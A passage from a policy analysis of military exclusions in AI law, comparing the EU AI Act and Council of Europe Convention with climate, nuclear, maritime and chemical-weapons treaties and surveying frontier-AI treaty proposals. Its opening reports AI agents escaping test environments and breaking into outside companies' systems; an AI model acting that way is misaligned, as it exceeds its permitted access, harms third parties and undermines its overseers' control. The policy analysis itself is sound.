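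Events in 2026 have put the research exemption in dispute. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had behaved unexpectedly during an internal test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

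The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Next Web, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The unit in charge had 36 people. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

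The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in October, after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had given it voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

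On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incident. The companies were testing, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. OpenAI's case is harder for the Commission in one respect. According to the company's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If that model was never on the market, OpenAI may have had no duties for it under the Act.

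The Commission has at least three possible answers:

- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If it was already on the market when the test took place, OpenAI owed the full set of duties for it.
- A provider's duty to assess risk covers development as well as release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
- Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that is attacking a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. This is the least promising of the three, since the Act seems to have planned field trials in mind, not accidents.

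The first answer is the safest, but it works only when a released model is involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A company that ran its riskiest tests only on unreleased models would be in a stronger legal position than OpenAI is now.

If the same agent had broken into the same civilian platform while a contractor was testing it for a European cyber command, the damage would have been identical. But the contractor could rely on Article 2(3) for the system and Article 2(8) for the test, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work and not on who gets hurt. If the underlying model was also on public sale, the AI Office could still ask its provider about the model's known weaknesses. It would have trouble learning much about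 the test, because the government could invoke the competence clause and keep the records classified. If the model had never been on sale, the Commission might have no one to send a request to. Hugging Face could still go to the police or sue if it could identify the source of the attack, which in July became public only through OpenAI's own disclosure.

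## How have other international agreements treated military activity?

None of the agreements compared here excludes defence as completely as the Council of Europe's Convention does. Arms-control treaties cover the armed forces because military weapons are the problem they address, while agreements on pollution, shipping and nuclear fuel tend to exempt some military activity and cover the rest. These agreements were chosen for contrast, so they don't show how common exclusion is in general. They are more useful for working out when governments accept limits on their own forces.

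### What the United States won at Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. The US limit was 7% below the 1990 level. Compliance depended on each country's national total, so any emissions not counted in that total were in effect exempt.

The US Defense Department wanted a blanket exemption from the Kyoto Protocol for all military operations and training. According to *Climate Treaty* (1997), a US government memo from the month before the protocol was adopted, no other agency or White House office supported this. The State Department didn't want to ask for any exemption, because it thought trying and failing would do more political damage at home than not trying. Its staff suggested that if the United States did ask, it should seek a decision of the parties late in the conference, which would attract less attention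 than a clause in the treaty.

The Pentagon then made narrower requests. It wanted exemptions for fuel used on international journeys and for multilateral operations, and a promise that US climate law would exempt military operations and training. It also wanted the United States to count the emissions of its own overseas bases. According to the memo, this apparent acceptance of responsibility would have made the US target easier to meet, because the country was bringing troops home.

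The UN climate conference adopted Decision 2/CP.3 on 11 December 1997, the same day as the Kyoto Protocol. The decision excludes emissions from fuel sold for international transport by ship or aircraft from national totals, whether the user is civilian or military. It also excludes emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations". Countries must report both separately. Emissions from all other operations count towards the total of one or more of the countries involved.

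Fuel burned by a fighter jet training over its own country therefore counted, while fuel burned by a military transport plane crossing an ocean did not. Emissions also counted if one country invaded another on its own. *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), an internal US summary, explains that the countries involved could agree how to divide such emissions, and that without an agreement they would be assigned to the country where they occurred. In that case, the invaded country would have had to account for the fuel the invader burned there.

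The exemption for multilateral operations was also open to interpretation. *Climate Change/Military*, a 1998 White House memo to President Clinton by Steinberg, Stern and colleagues, gave Desert Storm, Bosnia and Grenada as examples of operations the exemption covered. The UN Security Council had authorised force against Iraq in Desert Storm, but the General Assembly had condemned the 1983 invasion of Grenada as a violation of international law. As with the Convention's national-security exemption, the government that wanted the exemption would have been the first to decide what it covered.

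Later accounts often make the Kyoto exemption sound wider than it was. A December 2015 Guardian story, republished by Grist, describes the US armed forces as exempt from having to "fully report or act on" their emissions. The decision's text doesn't support that claim for domestic training and operations. Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, concluded from the internal papers that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics would have liked. *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes Hermann's commentary.

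### Why the exemption didn't bring the United States in

The 1998 summary gives three reasons for the US request: no country should hesitate to join a peacekeeping mission for fear of exceeding its emissions limit, allies should have no reason to refuse fuel to visiting forces, and US forces should stay ready to fight. The first two are fairly good reasons for a special accounting rule, since a country that sends troops on a UN mission adds to its own emissions for everyone's benefit.

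The readiness argument depends on how the military would have cut its emissions. The NCPA, a free-market think tank in the United States, objected that routine training was not exempt. It cited a military estimate that a 10% cut in fuel use would eliminate 328,000 miles of tank training and 210,000 flying hours a year. Those losses would follow only if the armed forces saved fuel by training less. According to the 1998 summary, the Defense Department had already cut its energy use by 25% since 1990, mainly through better energy management and base closures.

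Exempting the US armed forces would have had very little effect on the climate, according to the government's figures. Steinberg and colleagues attributed 1.4% of US carbon emissions to the whole Defense Department and 0.8% to operations and training. They recommended that the administration promise to oppose limits on operations and training at home, hoping to neutralise Republican attacks on the treaty. They thought the main risk was political, because other industries might ask for the same treatment or complain that they would have to make the Pentagon's share of the cuts. By November the administration had decided that domestic climate measures "shall not impair or adversely affect" military operations and training.

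But the United States never ratified the Protocol, despite the concession other governments had made to it. Inter Press Service reported at the time that Congress's main objection was that developing countries were doing too little, which an exemption for the armed forces could not address. The accounting rule outlasted the dispute. According to the 1998 summary, the parties to the underlying climate convention had adopted it, so it wasn't limited to countries that joined the Protocol.

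### What changed under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and which parts of its economy will contribute. According to a Guardian story in Grist, the agreement would end the automatic exemption for armed forces without requiring governments to cut military emissions. US officials said privately that the agreement had no provisions on the subject and left the decision to each state.

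Few governments seem to be asking their armed forces to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement. *Militaries and conflict* (2026), a report by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British group that campaigns for better reporting of military emissions, examines the climate plans that countries have submitted. No government explicitly committed in its plan to reducing military emissions, and the plans of the largest military spenders, including the United States, China and Russia, didn't mention their armed forces in any relevant way. A country-wide target can still cover military fuel without mentioning it, so this doesn't prove that every armed force is exempt.

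Under the UN climate reporting rules reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling*, each country must report its emissions in every category, in as much detail as possible. However, it may combine figures to protect "confidential business and military information", or enter the letter C, for confidential, instead of a number. The UN's expert reviewers can't publish any confidential data a country shows them.

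Reporting a separate emissions figure for the armed forces is voluntary. A government can include the diesel for army lorries under road transport and the heating of barracks under buildings. Those emissions still count towards the national total, but nobody outside the government can tell how much of it is military. Emissions from fuel for international flights and voyages are left out of the total. The "military emissions gap" that campaigners describe combines emissions that are counted in national totals but not identified as military with emissions that are left out, and only the omitted emissions make a country's total too low.

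### How good is the data?

Kinney, Weir and colleagues (2025) found in *Accounting for the Uncounted* that only six countries had reported clearly separate military figures for both stationary and mobile fuel use that year: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Hungary, Norway and Slovakia. Britain and France mixed theirs with other data. Japan, Poland, Turkey, China, India and Saudi Arabia reported nothing on their armed forces. The last three have looser reporting duties because the climate convention classes them as developing countries. The United States didn't submit an inventory.

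Readers may learn little about a country's military emissions from the figures it publishes. Russia, for example, reported 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2020, 21 million for 2021, 15 million for 2022 and 42 million for 2023 in the category that includes its military emissions. Alexander, in *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, points out that Russian military fuel use is unlikely to have fallen in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The category also includes civilian sources, and changes in those may explain the drop. The article's title slightly overstates the evidence, since Alexander finds that reporting has not changed dramatically from earlier years.

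National emissions inventories cover a country's own territory, so emissions from a foreign base can go unreported by both the country that runs it and the one that hosts it. Both Russia and Ukraine report emissions from occupied Ukrainian territory, which counts them twice. There is no agreed method for reporting a war's emissions. Kinney and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million tonnes for the first three years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, more than a quarter of which would come from rebuilding.

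The most widely cited estimate is that the world's armed forces and their suppliers produce about 5.5% of global emissions, not counting the effects of war. That is far more than the 1.4% in the 1998 White House memo, but the memo's figure was one department's share of one country's emissions, while the global estimate includes weapons factories. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, said in a press release accompanying Parkinson (2025), *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*, that most militaries report less than 10% of their carbon footprint. However, national totals may already count emissions from arms factories as industrial, so emissions that aren't reported as military aren't necessarily missing. Crawford (2026), in *How much does war contribute to the climate crisis?*, is more cautious and writes that nobody knows the full contribution of armed forces,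 arms makers and war.

Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding an annual total. Detailed fuel records for one air base could show an enemy when the squadrons there were preparing for an operation, but a single national figure published two years later would reveal much less. Kinney and colleagues note that governments already publish their military budgets and that outsiders can track many warships and aircraft in real time. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, publish separate military figures.

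Courts and climate negotiations have put little pressure on states to change this. The International Court of Justice didn't mention military emissions in its 2025 opinion on states' climate duties, according to Verfassungsblog's *Of Warming and Warzones* (2025). Judge Sarah Cleveland wrote in a separate declaration that countries should take them into account, but her declaration isn't part of the court's opinion. CEOBS's *COP31* (2026) points out that the programme for the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey had no day on peace, although two recent summits did.

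### Submarine fuel and warships

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Members under this ban must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include inspections, cameras, seals and accounting for the material.

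The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only on "peaceful" nuclear activities, and it doesn't ban every military use of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons may build a nuclear-powered submarine. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, it can withdraw the fuel from safeguards while the submarine uses it. It must first tell the agency, promise not to use the material in a weapon, and agree on when safeguards will resume. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Some European governments, including Italy's, wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships when they negotiated the treaty.

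For half a century no country used the narrow exemption in paragraph 14. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and both Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the IAEA on how to apply the exemption. This is a serious test of the inspection system because fuel for naval reactors can be highly enriched uranium, which is also suitable for bombs.

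The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have a much larger exemption, because the treaty doesn't require them to accept any safeguards. West Germany, Japan and others complained in the 1960s that inspections would burden only their industries, and in 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors. All five now accept some inspections, but not of their weapons programmes.

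Military ships have long been immune from enforcement by other countries, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves that immunity. Under Article 236, the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment don't apply to warships or to other state vessels on non-commercial service. But each government must ensure that these ships follow the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that don't impair their operations. The main treaty on pollution from ships, adopted in 1973, has a very similar clause. The major naval powers wanted to prevent coastal states from using environmental rules to stop or search their fleets.

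This is weaker than an ordinary duty but stronger than the defence exclusion in the AI Convention, because a navy still has to meet the standard where it reasonably can. The rest of the law of the sea also applies to warships. A coastal state can order a warship out of its waters for breaking the state's rules on passage, and the ship's home country is liable for any resulting damage.

The law of the sea also has an optional exemption, under which a government may declare that it won't accept compulsory dispute settlement for "military activities". Russia relied on such a declaration after it seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in 2018. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 2019, at a preliminary stage, that the seizure looked more like law enforcement, and ordered Russia to release the ships and their crews. An arbitral tribunal later treated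 part of the confrontation as military. In both rulings, outside judges decided whether the activity was military, a role that the AI Convention doesn't give to anyone.

### Treaties that cover the armed forces

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and nearly all the explosions it was meant to stop were military. Radioactive fallout from tests had alarmed the public since the 1950s, and India was among the first governments to call for a halt. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union another reason to negotiate.

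The treaty bans any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in those places. A government can't avoid the ban by calling an explosion a scientific experiment or a way to dig a canal, so nobody has to establish the explosion's purpose.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Governments could detect other tests from a distance, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, fallout dropped sharply,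 and the treaty did much more to reduce pollution than to slow the arms race.

Banned weapons were harder to define in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. It would have been absurd to ban chlorine, and a list of known nerve agents would have missed any new ones.

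The drafters instead defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits, and only as long as the type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
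- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A water company can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that loads the same chlorine into bombs has a chemical weapon. A defence laboratory may make a small amount of nerve agent to test protective suits, but several tonnes would be far more than that purpose requires. The treaty also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous agents for permitted purposes.

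The EU AI Act and the Chemical Weapons Convention both depend on purpose, but with opposite effects. A military purpose takes an AI system outside the Act, whereas the intention to use a chemical's toxicity in war brings a state's programme within the Convention's ban. Ordinary military activity remains legal under the Convention. The Convention's quantity test helps with proof, because an inspector can weigh a stockpile without knowing what its owner intended.

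The United States, one of the strongest supporters of the chemical weapons ban, at first planned to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. In 1991, after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush gave up both that demand and the right to use chemical weapons in retaliation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. A country can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state can't refuse, but it may cover equipment and remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is a reasonable model for protecting military secrets during an inspection, but it is largely untested because no country requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

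By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, most of it American and Russian. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

### What separates the cases

Two more treaties help test possible explanations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors.

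| Agreement | Main source of the harm | Cost of restraint to armed forces | Means of checking | Treatment of military activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto and Paris | Civilian | Possibly less training | Governments' own reports | Partly exempt, then left to governments |
| Nuclear safeguards | Possible military use of civilian material | Very high for nuclear powers | Inspectors | Weapons of five powers and submarine fuel exempt |
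| Law of the sea (pollution) | Mostly civilian | Possible limits on operations | Mostly the ship's own country | Exempt, with a weaker duty |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly civilian | Low, given stockpiles and substitutes | Production and trade figures | Covered |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Military | Low, since tests could move underground | Detection from a distance | Covered, except underground |
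| Chemical Weapons Convention | Military | Moderate | Declarations and inspectors | Covered |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Military | Seemed low | Almost none | Covered |

Whether a treaty exempts armed forces depends a good deal on how much of the harm they cause. If they cause nearly all of it, a treaty that exempts them achieves almost nothing. If they cause 0.8% of it, exempting them barely weakens the treaty, which is how Clinton's advisers reasoned. But a treaty can still cover the military when most of the harm comes from civilians. The Montreal Protocol controls how much of a chemical a country produces and trades, whoever the buyer is, which was easier than regulating military use directly would have been. Armed forces that relied on some of these chemicals to put out fires in tanks and aircraft had to use recycled stocks, find substitutes or ask for an exemption for a specific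 essential use.

Military value seems to matter at least as much. Nuclear weapons are more dangerous than chemical weapons, yet the five nuclear powers gave up only the chemical ones. Chemical weapons are unreliable in bad weather and much less effective against troops with protective equipment, and a country with nuclear weapons doesn't need them as a deterrent. Hindsight may exaggerate these limits, since both superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes until the end of the Cold War and their generals must have seen some use for them. Whether frontier AI's military value is closer to that of chemical or nuclear weapons is a separate question.

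Mutual benefit is the third factor. A government that stopped atmospheric tests or destroyed its nerve gas could expect its rivals to do the same, which made its own people safer. Climate limits also depend on others' restraint, but their benefit is spread over the whole world and many decades, and an army gets little direct protection from burning less fuel. The nuclear powers saw a benefit in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, which is partly why they accepted a treaty that favoured them so heavily.

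A treaty's limits often depend on how compliance can be verified. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests largely because they were hard to detect reliably from a distance. Nuclear submarine fuel is difficult to verify because close inspection could reveal the reactor's design. But for chemical weapons, negotiators agreed on access rules for inspectors that protect unrelated secrets.

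Governments can still agree to cover the armed forces without a reliable way to check compliance. They did so in the Biological Weapons Convention, when the United States had already renounced germ weapons and many officials doubted their military value. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose defence and commercial secrets.

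## What do the exclusions predict for a limit on frontier AI risk?

The exclusions in the AI Act and the Convention are decent evidence that governments would want special treatment for their armed forces and intelligence services under a limit on frontier AI risk. They are much weaker evidence that governments would leave military AI out altogether. The EU shaped both texts, and China did not help write either of them. A limit on catastrophic risk would also give governments a reason to want their rivals' military programmes covered, which the AI Act and the Convention did not give them.

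### From two exclusions to a forecast

The argument for expecting an exclusion runs like this:

1. Many of the governments that negotiated the AI Act and the Convention would also negotiate a frontier risk limit.
2. They kept security work out of both texts, although neither text asked much of them. The Convention has no court and no fines, and the Act's high-risk rules mostly require testing and records.
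3. A frontier risk limit would ask for more. Foreign inspectors might visit military data centres, and a government might have to stop a training run.
4. Governments that refused a small burden will refuse a large one.

Many of the same governments would indeed take part, but the United States and China would have the most to give up, because most of the leading developers are there. The AI Act was an EU negotiation, and China took no part in the Convention talks. The record therefore reveals most about governments that have few frontier developers to limit. (France, the home of Mistral, is a partial exception.)

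The two exclusions also shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether governments nearly always insist on excluding security work, and thinks an exclusion is three times as likely if they do. One exclusion raises the estimate to 75%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 90%. But the EU carried the AI Act's scope into the treaty talks, so the second exclusion was likely once the first was under way. The right figure is much closer to 75%. (The odds are invented, but the double counting is a real problem.)

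Some of the reasons for the exclusions wouldn't apply to a new treaty, because the legal limits on what the EU and the Council of Europe may regulate wouldn't bind the United States and China. But governments would want to keep secrets just as much.

The United States complicates the argument further. The Biden administration reportedly wanted the Convention to cover national security, though the treaty provided for no inspectors. The Trump administration later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing some uses of its models. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A government that objects so strongly to a supplier's contract terms would probably object to a foreign inspector too. The comparison is inexact because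 the dispute was about how the military could use a model, while a frontier risk limit might restrict only how developers train one.

The biggest gap in the argument is between its last two steps. A stricter treaty constrains a government more, but it can also benefit it more. When France kept its intelligence services out of the AI Act, Germany was in no greater danger and had little reason to object. But if an accident in a careless military AI programme could kill people everywhere, each government would want its own programme exempt and everyone else's covered. Governments in that position did accept limits on nuclear tests and chemical weapons, though the five nuclear powers exempted their own arsenals from inspection.

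The outcome of such a bargain would depend a good deal on how frightened the leaders were. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to care less about sovereignty the more they believe in a large-scale risk, and cites the inspections that countries accepted under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher. But the treaty is a weaker example than it seems, because fear made the great powers willing to have other countries inspected, and the inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons.

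### What an exclusion could cost

In a hypothetical example, ten developers work on frontier AI, and a treaty caps each one's yearly catastrophe risk at 1 in 100,000. Their combined yearly risk is then at most about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that two of the ten are military programmes outside the treaty, and that each runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The eight covered developers contribute 0.08 in 1,000 and the two exempt ones contribute 2 in 1,000. The total is about 2.08 in 1,000, roughly 21 times the original figure, and the two exempt programmes account for 96% of it. Tightening the cap on the other eight would barely reduce the total, which would still be 2 in 1,000 even if their risk fell to zero.

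The example assumes that every covered developer runs right at its cap, that accidents are independent, that the exempt programmes are 100 times riskier than the cap, and that no work moves from one group to the other. The result is sensitive to the last two assumptions:

| Version of the example | Yearly total | Share from exempt programmes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2.08 in 1,000 | 96% |
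| Only one programme is exempt | 1.09 in 1,000 | 92% |
| Exempt programmes are 10 times riskier than the cap | 0.28 in 1,000 | 71% |
| Exempt programmes keep to the cap anyway | 0.1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| Three more developers move their work under exempt military contracts | About 5 in 1,000 | 99% |
| No treaty, and all ten run at 1 in 1,000 | About 10 in 1,000 | Not applicable |

Whether the two military programmes would fail independently matters less. If both copied the same flawed design and would fail together, the total risk would fall to roughly 1 in 1,000, still about ten times the original figure.

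Nobody knows whether military programmes would be riskier than civilian ones. Secrecy keeps out independent testers, and fear of a rival encourages developers to rush. But a military laboratory might guard its models better and connect them to fewer outside systems. All known cases of models breaking out of tests in 2026 came from companies, though an army could have kept a similar incident secret.

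The AI Act's exclusion applies no matter who carries out the work. If a frontier treaty copied that clause, a company could escape the cap by doing its riskiest training for a defence ministry, which is the danger described in the row on military contracts. The exclusion would then leave exempt work unregulated and also increase the amount of it.

The last row gives the best argument for accepting an exclusion. A treaty that leaves out two programmes misses its target badly, but it still removes nearly four-fifths of the risk that ten unrestrained developers would create. Whether the exclusion is worth accepting depends on how much harder it would be to negotiate full coverage.

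In the example, full coverage would cut the 10-in-1,000 risk by about 9.9 in 1,000, and a treaty with two exempt programmes would cut it by about 7.9. Holding out for full coverage is therefore the better bet only if its chance of success is at least roughly 80% of the weaker treaty's. If governments had a 50% chance of agreeing on the weaker treaty, full coverage would need at least a 40% chance. If five developers were exempt, the weaker treaty would remove only about half the risk, and full coverage would need at least a 25% chance. The calculation ignores later effects. A partial treaty might lead to a better one, or might leave governments thinking they had dealt with the problem.

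### What current proposals cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty, which covers governments as fully as companies. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction.

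The draft works mainly by limiting computing power. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs above 10²² operations need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since a laboratory could otherwise use them to build a more capable model without more computing power.

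This draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, so a government couldn't justify a violation by saying it was training a model for missile defence. The technical body that runs the system can authorise exceptions, and the draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not defence. Either the United States or China could veto such an exception.

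Scher and colleagues make one concession to armies and intelligence agencies. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The monitoring must still show that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training. In the draft's commentary, they acknowledge that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if countries saw the rules as unfair.

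The draft has a less obvious weakness in military coverage. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the inspected state can't refuse. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the two countries run their own verification and forbidding each to interfere with the other's satellites and similar methods.

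Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Their draft is good evidence that someone can write a treaty without a military exclusion, but it gives little idea of what governments would sign.

Finke focuses more on how a limit would end. In the paper's main scenario, NATO members and China agree to cap computing power. A party that feels threatened can withdraw after giving notice and explaining the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

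A right to withdraw could replace a military exclusion, or make one less necessary. A government that worried about falling behind could accept full coverage because it could leave later. If it left, the other parties would get a warning, whereas under an exclusion they might never learn about its military programme. But a withdrawal by the United States or China could bring down the whole agreement, including the limits on companies. Parties may also dispute a withdrawal, as happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

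Public appeals are much shorter than draft treaties and mostly don't address military or national-security exclusions. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement made no exception for governments. A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. Its organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, so they clearly thought red lines could apply to military AI. But a ban on one military use wouldn't stop an army from training a dangerous model.

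On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that is one sentence long according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories, who numbered 1,324 by early August, asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

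The sentence doesn't distinguish between companies and governments, but the people who build the tools will have to, because a monitoring device for a commercial data centre may not be acceptable in a classified one. OpenAI endorsed the letter and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That would put a government with its own military programmes in charge of designing tools that might monitor those programmes.

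Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and in November 2026 outlined his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan proposes legislation that would require frontier laboratories to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would enforce these rules on companies, but a government laboratory would need a separate check, since an agency is unlikely to block its own government's most valued project.

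Amodei also has reason to care about state programmes because he is concerned that authoritarian governments could build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted in Willison 2026). Anyone with that concern should want a treaty to cover the Chinese state as well as Chinese companies. China would presumably ask for the treaty to cover the US government too.

### What the United States and China have agreed

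The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, and their written statements differ from what officials said afterwards.

| Date | Commitment | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by or in November | Written statements from both governments |
| 25–26 September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
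| 26 September | A planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries | Written Chinese statement |
| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Remark by the US Treasury Secretary |

The September statements followed President Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical wording from both on the dialogue and the channel. Neither passage mentions limits on development, excludes military incidents from the channel, or obliges anyone to report them.

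China's foreign ministry announced the military memorandum in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum concerns crises in general and isn't an AI agreement. In preparation for the summit, economic officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments have so far kept AI and military communications on separate tracks, which would make it easy to negotiate a limit on companies and leave defence to other negotiators.

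The November meeting took place in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

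Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account used the broader phrase "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent's two formulations also differ in meaning. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without human approval would break a rule that humans must be involved in *any* military decision, but it might comply with a rule about *major* military actions.

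Even so, the November remark counts against the prediction that governments will always exclude military AI. The one substantive limit the two leaders reportedly discussed applies *only* to the military, and it goes further than their countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The leaders seem willing to talk about military AI when a rule requires them to give up little and both sides fear the same accident.

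But the rule concerns the use of AI in war, and a frontier risk limit would also have to cover the development of models. An army could keep a human in every firing decision and still train a model that escapes its control. The promise is also easy to make, because neither side can readily check the other. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported during the September summit that Xi was urging AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's support for safeguards in general doesn't show that China would let anyone inspect its military's computers.

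### Four possible scopes

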